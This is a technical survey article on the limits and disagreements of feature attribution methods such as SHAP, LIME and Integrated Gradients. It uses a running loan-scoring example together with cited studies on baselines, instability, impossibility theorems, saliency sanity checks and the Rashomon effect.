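SHAP needs to know what the model would predict if some features were unknown, and there are two ways to work that out. With $S$ for the known features and $\bar{S}$ for the rest,

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

The marginal version fills in the unknown features from applicants in general, while the conditional version uses only applicants who share the known features. The two agree if the features are independent. The proof that Shapley values are the only attributions with certain desirable properties does not help to choose between the two versions, because it takes $v$ as given.

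Suppose the bank also records the average income in each applicant's neighbourhood. The loan model ignores this feature, but neighbourhood income follows the applicant's own income so closely that either reveals the other, and neither is related to debt. Marginal SHAP gives her income 2 points and the neighbourhood's 0. In conditional SHAP, whichever income becomes known first gets all 2 points and the other gets none. Averaging over both orders gives each 1 point.

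In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so marginal SHAP gave it no credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some because it correlates with features the model did use.

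"True to the Model or True to the Data?" argues that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A refused applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so her explanation should be "true to the model", which means using marginal values. The paper tests this by training a logistic regression on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranking each applicant's features by each kind of SHAP value, and setting up to ten of them to their averages in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost certain to happen, because in a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature averages $\mu_i$, the marginal SHAP value is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, which is exactly how much the log-odds of default fall when feature $i$ is set to its average. The conclusion still seems right for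 the applicant. A conditional explanation could name her neighbourhood as a reason even if the model doesn't use it, and moving house would then leave her score unchanged.

A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug cares more about the disease than any one model. Chen and colleagues simulated this case with real gene measurements and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group, so it recovered more of the 40 genes at every point in the ranking.

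*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates that the marginal version runs the model on combinations of features that hardly occur in the training data, such as a very high earner in the poorest neighbourhood, so the model's outputs there are extrapolations. The conditional version keeps to realistic combinations, but it is much harder to estimate. It also makes it harder to tell which of two correlated features the model uses, such as weight or body mass index, and for that reason *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) recommends the marginal version for finding faults in a model. However, the conditional version can help reveal indirect use of a feature. If a bank removes ethnicity from its model and conditional SHAP still gives ethnicity a large share, other features may be acting as proxies for it. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a "Shapley value"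 is underdetermined unless the version is reported with it.

### One method, different answers

Random sampling can also make a single method give different explanations of the same decision. This is the most frequent criticism of LIME, according to *Green LIME* (2025). For SHAP, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives the example of a credit applicant whom a neural network rejected with high confidence. In one run, the top three reasons were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In a second run of the same software on the same model, they were her savings, her current account and her credit history.

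The two runs used different random samples of 100 past applicants as the baseline. Both times, the bank meant to compare her with its applicants in general, so the difference is better seen as sampling error than as answers to two slightly different questions. Replacing the random sample with a fixed summary of typical applicants made the runs more alike, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on all the training data. An explanation that stays the same from run to run may still be far from the intended answer.

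Testing whether a change in an explanation is real requires measuring how much the explanation varies by chance. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this for a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel kept the model fixed, rounded people's ages to the middle of broad age bands, and compared the resulting change in the explanations with the variation between repeated runs on unrounded ages. KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than this noise under all six ways of rounding, and the median ratio of change to noise ranged from 2.4 to 59. LIME's changed by more than the noise under only two, so a study without repeated runs might have mistaken noise for an effect of rounding in the other four.

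For KernelSHAP, Patel proves that rounding amounts to explaining the unchanged model at a different input against a different baseline, which accounts for the shift. The shift was less dramatic than the factor of 59 makes it sound, since the order of the features hardly changed and the top three typically stayed the same.

Explanations can also differ between two nearly identical inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed an early measure of this, the largest change in the explanation $\phi$ relative to the change in the input, within a small distance $\epsilon$:

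$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

In one experiment, an image classifier recognised a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. Researchers found an altered copy, almost indistinguishable to the eye, that the model put in the same class with a probability of 0.7307, yet the two saliency maps looked very different. The researchers had searched for the worst case, so the example does not show what usually happens. But ordinary random noise on images of handwritten digits also changed some explanations considerably, including LIME's, while the predicted probabilities barely changed.

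Whether this is a fault in the explanation depends on the model. In the loan example, applicants with the same income and debts of 1,900 and 2,100 get the same score. The gradient for debt is +0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second, and both are right because the score peaks between them. A method that gave both applicants the same gradient would be more stable but less faithful to the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that explanations used to find faults in a model may need to follow its irregularities, but they want stable explanations when the aim is to learn about the world. A user who sees only the explanations can't tell whether a difference between them reflects the model or a fault in the method. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) describes the same problem with LIME, whose instability may come from the sampling, the input or the model itself.

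### Five ways to remove a patch of water

Changing what replaces a removed feature can reverse an explanation. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) tests this on a neural network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images, using a dataset of about 450 images from eleven floods. The method alters one patch of the image at a time and measures how the predicted probability of water changes in the rest of the area that the model had marked as water. A patch gets a positive relevance if altering it lowers that probability, which means the patch supported the prediction, and a negative relevance if altering it raises the probability.

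One study compared five ways of altering a patch of an image. Three fill the patch with a single value: the darkest value in the data, the average value of dry background, or a value drawn at random from the patch's surroundings. The fourth pastes in a patch from another image, and the fifth shuffles the patch's own pixels. In one group of images, mostly of wide rivers, filling patches with the average background value gave water a positive relevance and the background a negative one. Shuffling reversed both signs, although the model, images and patch size (32 by 32 pixels) were the same.

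The reversal makes sense because each alteration changes the image differently. Filling a patch of river with background removes the water. Shuffling keeps the dark pixels and destroys only their arrangement, which matters at a shoreline but hardly at all in open water. Filling a patch of dry land with the darkest value makes it resemble water, which looks dark on radar. This changes the model's output, so the map marks the land as important.

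The explanation also depends on patch size. The largest patches, at 128 by 128 pixels, each cover a sixteenth of the image and often contain both river and bank, so a single relevance score covers both. Smaller patches separate the two but get lower relevance, because altering less of the image changes the prediction less.

Schlegel and Hänsch then removed regions in order of relevance and tracked the Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and actual water and is 1 for a perfect match. If a map is faithful, the score should drop early. For the wide rivers, the score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals when regions were ranked using average background. When they were ranked using the darkest value, it began to fall clearly only after about 70%. The test also depends on a choice of alteration, and it replaced water with average background, which is nearly the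 same alteration that produced the better ranking and may have favoured it. Even so, in three of the five groups of images, the average-background maps ranked dry land above water and did poorly. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that no alteration is more faithful in general.

### What a disagreement can reveal

Sarpong and Commey's principle, that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share their settings, would dismiss most of these conflicts. They propose a checklist of ten things that every study reporting attributions should state:

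- For the question: the model and the exact output under explanation, what counts as a feature, and the baseline.
- For the method: what an absent feature means, the path or sampling scheme, which mathematical properties hold, and the number of samples and random seeds.
- For the evidence: whether the explanation changes when someone randomises the model's weights or training labels, at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

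With these details, a reader could resolve every conflict in the loan table.

The checklist is sound, but the principle behind it goes too far. Two methods that share all their settings are nearly the same method, so any remaining difference is probably a computing error and reveals little about the model. Differences between methods with different settings can reveal a good deal about it. In the loan example, Integrated Gradients gives debt +3 against a baseline of no debt, so the score must rise with debt somewhere between 0 and 3,000. The gradient is negative, so the score must then fall before debt reaches 3,000. Similarly, if a feature gets zero from marginal SHAP and a large value from conditional SHAP, the model does not use that feature directly, but the feature carries information about others that the model does use. *XALIGN* (2026) also treats disagreement as a source of insight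 into the model, and identifies the lack of tools for understanding it as the problem. Drawing such conclusions requires knowing the settings, so the checklist is still needed.

A practitioner cannot use the checklist or the principle alone to decide which answer to act on. The data scientists who fell back on a favourite method had to give somebody one explanation, and a full list of settings would not have been enough to choose it. Practitioners can often choose by what the explanation is for. An applicant who asks what to change should be told the effect of small changes to her current finances or, better, that repaying 1,000 would raise her score by 1 point and repaying everything would lower it by 3. An auditor who asks why the applicant scored higher than someone with no debt and an average income needs the baseline of (0, 0). The practitioner should decide which question to answer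 before looking at the explanations, since otherwise it is easy to pick the baseline that gives the most convenient reason.

Some questions are too vague to determine which method to use. An analyst who asks whether a flood model relies on water has not specified what should replace the water in the test. Dry land and shuffled pixels are both reasonable choices, but they can produce different maps, and she would mislead her colleagues if she showed them only one. She can instead report both results, for example that in scenes with wide rivers, the model became less sure of the remaining water when dry land replaced a patch of river, and more sure when the patch's pixels were shuffled.

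## What an attribution fails to tell even when methods agree

Several methods can agree about a decision because they share a weakness. Suppose a bank records each applicant's total monthly deposits, which include her earnings and any transfers from her other accounts. Only earnings predict repayment, so the model learns to subtract the transfers from the deposits. If an applicant transfers more money than most, the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give her transfers a negative attribution. Transferring another 100 would not change her score, because it would also add 100 to her deposits, but the attributions would probably lead her to conclude that the bank penalises transfers.

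Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relationship with the outcome, but it lets the model remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports proofs that all four of these methods, and several others, give credit to suppressor variables. The attributions are defensible because the model does subtract transfers, but they mislead anyone who wants to know what predicts repayment. Comparing the methods would not reveal this problem.

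### Different models with identical attributions

Two models can also have the same attributions and respond to changes in opposite ways. Compare the earlier loan model $f$ with a simpler one, $g$:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 - x_1^2 + 2x_2, \qquad g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2.$$

For the applicant who owes 3,000 and earns 1,000 more than average, Integrated Gradients and SHAP both attribute 3 points to debt and 2 to income under $f$ and under $g$, with no debt and an average income as the baseline. But if she repays 500, her score rises by 0.75 under $f$ and falls by 0.5 under $g$. She cannot tell from the attributions which model the bank uses.

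Bilodeau and colleagues, who released their paper as a preprint in 2022 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2024, prove that this problem is general. They treat reading an attribution as a hypothesis test. The reader wants to know whether the model has some property, for example that repaying 500 would raise this applicant's score. She looks at the attribution $\phi$ and answers yes with probability $h(\phi)$, which is 0 or 1 if she follows a fixed rule. Let $H_1$ be the set of models that have the property and $H_0$ the set of models that lack it. The quality of the test is then

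$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in H_1} h\big(\phi(f, x)\big), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h\big(\phi(f, x)\big)\big].$$

A test's sensitivity is its lowest probability of correctly answering yes across all models that have the property, and its specificity is its lowest probability of correctly answering no across all models that don't. A perfect test scores 1 on both. Someone who ignores the attribution and answers yes with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1.

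The theorem concerns methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of other models, its attributions are the sums of theirs. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. For any such method, any test and any moderately rich class of models,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

No way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to beat guessing when predicting how the model responds to small changes in the input.

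Most of the proof follows from the two loan models. The right answer is yes for $f$ and no for $g$, but their attributions are the same, so the reader says yes with the same probability $p$ for both. Her sensitivity is therefore at most $p$ and her specificity at most $1 - p$.

What remains is to find such a pair for other questions and other inputs. Consider a model that adds up one term $f_i$ per feature. Integrated Gradients with a single baseline, and marginal SHAP with any baseline distribution, give each feature

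$$\phi_i = f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\, f_i(X_i),$$

where $X_i$ is the feature's value in the baseline. One can change the second part of this formula without touching the model's behaviour near the input. For example, keep the debt curve of $f$ exactly as it is for debts between 2,500 and 3,500, but redraw it for smaller debts so that it starts at 3 points instead of 0. The attribution to debt drops from 3 to 0. If the curve starts at 10 points, the attribution is −7. Repaying 500 still adds 0.75 points in every version. The same trick works with any other local behaviour, so every attribution is compatible with every answer to the reader's question.

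This requires the class of models to include the redrawn curves. Neural networks easily meet this condition because a few straight segments per feature are enough. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the region the reader is asking about, since otherwise redrawing the curve at the baseline would change the local behaviour too.

The theorem is about what attribution methods fail to reveal when they satisfy both completeness and linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. It does not rule out having both properties. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) does prove that certain properties are incompatible, but it is about feature rankings that change when someone retrains a model on correlated features.

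### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not apply if the reader already knows that the model is linear. A feature with weight $\beta_i$ then has an attribution of $\beta_i (x_i - x'_i)$, and dividing by its difference from the baseline recovers the weight, which gives the effect of any change. The theorem also does not apply to the gradient, because the gradient is not complete. The gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change by definition, but it is little help in predicting the effect of a large one, such as repaying half a debt.

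Sensitivity and specificity are also worst-case measures, taken over every model in the class. A real bank's model might be far from the worst case. If the bank had forced its score to fall whenever debt rises, neither $f$ nor $g$ would be possible, and the reader would know the direction of the effect before seeing any attribution. The theorem shows that attributions can fail completely, but not how often they do for models that people actually train.

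Bilodeau and colleagues addressed that question with experiments on eight datasets, using two practical tasks. One was recourse, where the reader wants to know which change would improve the outcome. The other was finding spurious features, which the model responds to but shouldn't. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the ROC curves, which show a test's sensitivity at each level of specificity, often ran close to the diagonal line that guessing produces. This result matters more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody had built these models to be difficult.

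The loan model shows how an auditor looking for spurious features could go wrong. An applicant who owes 4,000 gets the same number of points for her debt as someone who owes nothing, because $4 \times 4 - 4^2 = 0$. With no debt as the baseline, the attribution to debt is 0. An auditor who concluded from this that the model ignores debt would be wrong, because the applicant would gain 4 points by repaying 2,000.

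As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly to find out. For the applicant who owes 3,000, the bank could compute the score at seven debts, from 0 to 3,000 in steps of 500. Under $f$, it would find that her score peaks at 6 when she has repaid 1,000. Under $g$, it would find that any repayment lowers her score. These seven queries would settle a question that no complete and linear attribution could.

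This takes many queries when many features can change at once. A full search over ten features with eight possible values each would take more than a billion. But random sampling is often good enough. If at least 5% of the changes open to an applicant would get her approved, 59 random tries have about a 95% chance of finding one, however many features there are. Showing by sampling that no such change exists is much harder.

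Querying also requires access to the model, which the bank has but the applicant usually doesn't. And it only works for precise questions, so a practitioner who wants to know "what mattered" in a decision first has to turn that into something like "which single change would have reversed it?"

### Shapley values for features that make no difference

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a separate criticism of Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, comparing them with explanations from formal logic. Such an explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. Dropping any feature from the set would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

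*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example with four yes/no features. It is equivalent to an alarm with a maintenance switch and three sensors, which sounds only when the switch is off and exactly one sensor has triggered. When the switch is off and no sensor has triggered, the alarm is silent. The three untriggered sensors guarantee this whether the switch is on or off, so the switch is irrelevant. Yet the switch's Shapley value is 0.172, while each sensor's is −0.120, so ranking the features by the size of their attributions would put the switch first.

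The reason is that this calculation averages over all 16 possible inputs, treating them as equally likely. The alarm sounds for 3 of the 16, and all 3 are among the 8 inputs with the switch off, so learning that the switch is off doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value includes this increase even though it is irrelevant to an input where all the sensors are quiet.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features to find out how common such cases are. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs, but this happens for only about 10% of inputs overall. An irrelevant feature ranks first, as in the alarm example, for about 0.16% of inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) later proved, in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, that functions with these problems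 exist for any number of features above two or three.

Most of those functions don't resemble trained models, so evidence from published models is more convincing. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) examines a decision tree that diagnoses meningococcal disease from nine features, such as age, vomiting and neck stiffness. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible combinations of feature values, or about 20%.

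The opposite error is also possible, where a feature that matters gets a Shapley value of 0. *Explainability is Not a Game*, the version of the argument in *Communications of the ACM*, imagines a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student takes. The model predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 4 or 7 if they study arts, depending on whether they come from a rural or an urban home, and 0 if they don't. For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, only honours status matters to the prediction of 1. Yet its Shapley value is 0, while her home gets 0.08 and her field of study gets −0.5. Learning her honours status first lowers the expected number from 17/12 to 1, while learning it last raises the number from 1/2 to 1. Averaged over all orders, these effects cancel.

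### Replies to the logical criticism

A defender of SHAP can answer that it was meant to divide up the gap between the average output and this one, not to find features that guarantee a prediction. The division in the alarm example is reasonable on those terms, because the switch made an alarm more likely and the quiet sensors made it less likely, so their signs differ. Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate this point about signs and reject it because the switch plays no part in producing the silence or ending it. Each side is right about its own question, but the critics have the stronger case against the usual label, "feature importance", since few people would expect the only feature that matters to have an importance of zero.

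The choice of baseline also matters here. The alarm example assumes that the switch is on half the time. If it were on only 10% of the time, with everything else unchanged, its Shapley value would fall to 0.034 and each sensor's would be −0.124, so the sensors would rank first. An irrelevant feature would still get some credit, but the ranking would no longer mislead. A realistic baseline can therefore reduce the problem in some cases.

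Other researchers responded by proposing replacements. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) lists several, including measures from the study of voting power. The critics have also changed their position. In 2023, they called the whole concept of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* that Shapley values can still be used if SHAP scores are redefined. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) blame SHAP's use of the expected output as the payoff $v(S)$.

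Their corrected scores base the payoff on logical explanations. A set of features is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. Each sensor in the alarm example then gets 1/3 and the switch gets 0, while the honours student's status gets 1 and her other features get 0. These numbers fit the intuitive answer much better, but they no longer account for the gap between the prediction and the average, so a loan applicant could not read them as points gained or lost. Checking that a set of features guarantees a prediction can also take a lot of computation when the model is large.

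### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Some explanations depend very little on the model they are supposed to explain. The best-known evidence comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and separately trained networks on images with shuffled labels. A map of what a network has learned should change a good deal in both tests. Plain gradient maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed and still outlined the object in the picture. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Two methods with this fault could agree closely and look convincing while revealing almost nothing about the classifier.

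Randomisation tests then became standard in evaluating new methods, but later work found limits to them. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the original results came from the choice of tasks. If the object is the only relevant thing in the picture, maps for quite different models may all correctly highlight it. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily score well on such tests, because a map made of noise also changes when the weights do. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a method is faithful, though failing it is a reason for suspicion.

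Adebayo and colleagues followed up in 2022 with a more practical test. They trained models to rely on spurious signals and checked whether explanations would expose those signals. The explanations were of little use when the viewer did not already know which signal to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. All of these failures were accidental, but a developer can also deliberately build a model whose explanations look harmless. An auditor who suspects this should ask for access to the model itself, since several reassuring explanations from its owner would be little better evidence than one.

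## Equally accurate models that give different reasons

Someone with access to the bank's model can determine what that model does, but the bank could often have trained another one that predicts repayment equally well and gives different reasons. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell very different stories. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) imagines a researcher who wants to predict an outcome from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. In the three such equations Breiman wrote out, only one variable appears more than once, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the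 same simple data, starting from different random weights. He found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error, each giving a different picture of the data.

Researchers now call the set of near-best models the Rashomon set. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance, then

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon\}.$$

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the subject. It attributes the effect to information missing from any finite dataset, which allows several models to fit the data equally well. Developers' choices determine which of these models they get. Some choices are deliberate, such as preferring a simple model, while others follow convention or are arbitrary, such as the random seed used in training.

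The earlier loan model gives an applicant 2 points for her own income and ignores her neighbourhood's, although the two nearly always match. A second model that used neighbourhood income instead would predict repayment almost equally well, but marginal SHAP would give the 2 points to neighbourhood income. Each explanation is faithful to its model, but moving to a richer area would raise her score only under the second. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful attribution depends on which model training happened to produce. Two agents that always choose the same actions may likewise rely on different features.

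### Five models that make the same prediction

Thackshanaramana trained five models on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, criminal justice and other fields to measure how often accurate models give different reasons for the same prediction. Four of the models combine decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The comparison covered only test cases for which all five made the same yes-or-no prediction, 68.3% of cases on average. Comparing SHAP values across all ten pairs of models gave 93,510 comparisons.

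The study reports how often the top three features differed across 20 of the datasets. The last two columns show what random rankings would produce:

| Result for a pair of models | Share of pairs | Random, 7 features | Random, 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one top-three feature differs | 76.8% | 97% | 99.9% |
| No top-three feature in common | 8.0% | 11% | 60% |

Two models count towards the 76.8% if their top three features differ at all. Swapping the third and fourth features is enough, even when their attributions are almost equal. The 76.8% consists of 68.8% of pairs that shared one or two of their top three features and 8.0% that shared none, an extreme form of disagreement that is impossible with fewer than six features. These figures don't show how often the main reason changed, because they ignore the order within the top three. Across the whole ranking, 35.4% of pairs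 had a rank correlation below 0.5.

On census data, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same income predictions for 200 people. XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would find a warning sign only in the explanations of the logistic regression model.

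Rank correlations averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model, because trees can represent interactions between features and a weighted sum cannot. Suppose half the applicants have a sufficient income and, independently, half have a good credit history. One model multiplies these two features, each coded as 1 or 0, and approves scores above 0.5. Another adds them and approves scores above 1.5. Both models approve only applicants who have both features, so they always make the same decision.

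An applicant with the income but not the credit history gets a different explanation from each model. Measured against the average applicant, her SHAP values are +0.125 for income and −0.375 for credit history under the multiplying model, and +0.5 and −0.5 under the adding model. Her credit history is three times as important as her income in the first explanation and equally important in the second. The explanations differ because SHAP is applied to the models' scores, which are different. If it were applied to the decision to approve or refuse, its values would be the same for both models.

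The models in the study agreed even less than these two, since they only had to make the same yes-or-no prediction about the case at hand, and one might have been 51% sure while another was 99% sure. Their average accuracy also differed slightly, from 79.2% for the logistic regression to between 81.8% and 82.7% for the tree models. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in what the models predict.

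To rule out chance variation in training, Thackshanaramana also trained pairs of XGBoost models on identical data with different random seeds. Their explanations had a rank correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. However, *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that XGBoost produces the same model whatever the seed, unless the user tells it to sample rows or features at random. The models in each pair were probably identical, so their perfect agreement does not show that different tree models would agree.

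Retraining can also change a model's explanations, more clearly in neural networks than in tree or linear models. Among pairs of networks, 34.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5, compared with 10.0% of tree pairs, 6.7% of linear pairs and 40% to 49% of pairs of different types. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) varied one source of randomness at a time in pools of 100 networks. On tabular data, the networks' top features generally overlapped less when the starting weights changed than when the order of the training examples did. Changing the starting weights also often produced fewer near-best models, so a small Rashomon set does not guarantee consistent explanations.

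### Why no ranking can fit every good model

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads released in May 2026, proves a limit on what any ranking of features can achieve. It concerns global importance scores, which measure how much a feature matters to a model as a whole. A common choice is the average size of the feature's SHAP values over many cases. One might want a ranking based on such scores to have three properties:

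- It is faithful to every good model. If a model gives feature $j$ a higher score than feature $k$, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- It is stable, meaning that the same ranking applies to every good model.
- It is total, meaning that it puts one feature above the other in every pair. (The paper calls this completeness, but it has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.)

Suppose that two good models, $f$ and $f'$, order two features in opposite ways:

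$$\phi_j(f) > \phi_k(f), \qquad \phi_k(f') > \phi_j(f').$$

A total ranking must put either $j$ or $k$ first. If it puts $j$ first for $f$, stability requires it to put $j$ first for $f'$ too, but $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to $f'$. If it puts $k$ first for $f$, it is not faithful to $f$. Therefore, no ranking can be total, stable and faithful.

Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean 4, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumption, though there was little doubt because the proof is so short. The important question in practice is whether good models really do order features in opposite ways.

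Two equally accurate models can rank a pair of features in opposite orders if the features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping the two features' roles throughout a good model produces another that is just as accurate but reverses their order. Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough to make their order unstable. In a breast cancer dataset, two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48% across retrained models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, flipped only 2% of the time because one feature clearly mattered more. In a LendingClub dataset of 32,581 loans, all three pairs of correlated features were stable for the same reason.

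### How common the reversals are

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues trained XGBoost 20 times, with random sampling and different seeds, on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if three or more of the 20 models ranked at least one pair of correlated features in the opposite order from the other models. They found that 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among those with 20 or more.

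This standard is easy to meet. The paper's introduction describes the result as a change in the most important feature, but a swap between the 14th and 15th features would count just as much. The paper also calls 68% a lower bound, because a sample of 20 models will often miss a pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. But the survey can also overcount. A pair that truly flips only 5% of the time has about a 7.5% chance of flipping in at least three of 20 models. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, it would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable.

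The paper's main example is a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which typically have a correlation of about 0.7 to 0.85 in lending data. Caraker and colleagues write that over 20 retrainings, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. The reason in a refusal letter would then depend on the random seed. The effect was weaker in their own simulations. When the two features had a correlation of 0.99, the order flipped only 8% of the time. In another simulation, 28% of the reasons for refusal changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, but none changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7.

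### From global scores to single decisions

The survey ranked features for a model as a whole, whereas a refused applicant needs an explanation of one decision. Caraker and colleagues argue that explanations of single decisions are on average at least as unstable as global scores, because averaging over many cases reduces noise. But averaging can also remove real differences between features. Suppose debt contributes about 3 points and income about 1 for half of the applicants, and the reverse is true for the other half. If retraining moves each number by no more than 0.1, each applicant's main reason stays the same. Yet both features have a global average of about 2, so tiny changes decide which ranks first. An unstable global ranking therefore does not show that individual explanations are unstable.

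The theorem applies to single decisions because its proof doesn't depend on the scores being averages. It holds for one applicant's attributions whenever two good models rank them in opposite orders.

One of the paper's simulations measured this using five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and three unrelated features. Of 6,602 refused applicants, 43.2% got a different main reason depending on which of 25 retrained models the researchers used. That figure seems to include applicants for whom only one of the 25 models differed. The most common change was between salary and bonus, which would matter little to an applicant, since either reason means she earns too little.

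### Averaging over retrained models

As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models with different seeds and averaging each feature's global SHAP score. If the difference between two correlated features is too small to distinguish from chance, the bank reports a tie. This gives up the total ranking in exchange for a stable one. The number of models required depends on the average gap $\Delta$ between the two features' scores and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of that gap across models. To get the order wrong no more than 5% of the time, the bank needs about

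$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. Twenty-five are enough if the gap is at least a third of its standard deviation. For the two breast cancer measurements, the gap was only about 0.15 standard deviations, so the formula requires 120 models. With 25, the order still flipped 29.8% of the time. The paper reports no flips with 50, but there were only 50 models to draw from, so any average over 50 different models would have been the same one.

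More basically, the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, which may not match the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank's model uses only the applicant's own income, but her income and her neighbourhood's income are tied in importance across retrained models. If the bank reports both as reasons, she might move house even though moving would not change the model's decision. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a refusal letter could name income and debt ratio as joint main factors, but that might be false of the model that refused her. For finding faults in a deployed model, they recommend using that model's own SHAP values with a warning about instability, which seems to be what the refused applicant needs too.

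The bank could avoid the mismatch by deploying the average of the 25 models. SHAP is linear, so if the models share a baseline, averaging their signed attributions for a decision gives exactly the averaged model's attributions. Breiman suggested combining models to reduce the Rashomon effect and cited a case where this also improved accuracy. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) found that combining models brings their explanations closer together.

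### Whether the explanation method is at fault

A defender of SHAP can reply that all this variation reflects real differences between the models. Caraker and colleagues agree, since SHAP correctly computes each model's Shapley values. If two models use different features, a method that gave them identical explanations would obscure that difference.

In one experiment, they tested this reply by running KernelSHAP 20 times on a single neural network, with a different random baseline sample each time, and 11% of feature pairs were unstable. When they retrained the network 20 times, 87% of pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the models.

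The explanation method affects how much of the variation appears. For tree models trained on the same data, 41% of pairs were unstable when measured with SHAP and 91% when measured with permutation importance, which scores a feature by the effect of shuffling its values. LIME's linear fit makes different types of model look more alike. Thackshanaramana found a much smaller gap between types with LIME (0.078) than with SHAP (0.261), though the LIME test covered only five datasets.

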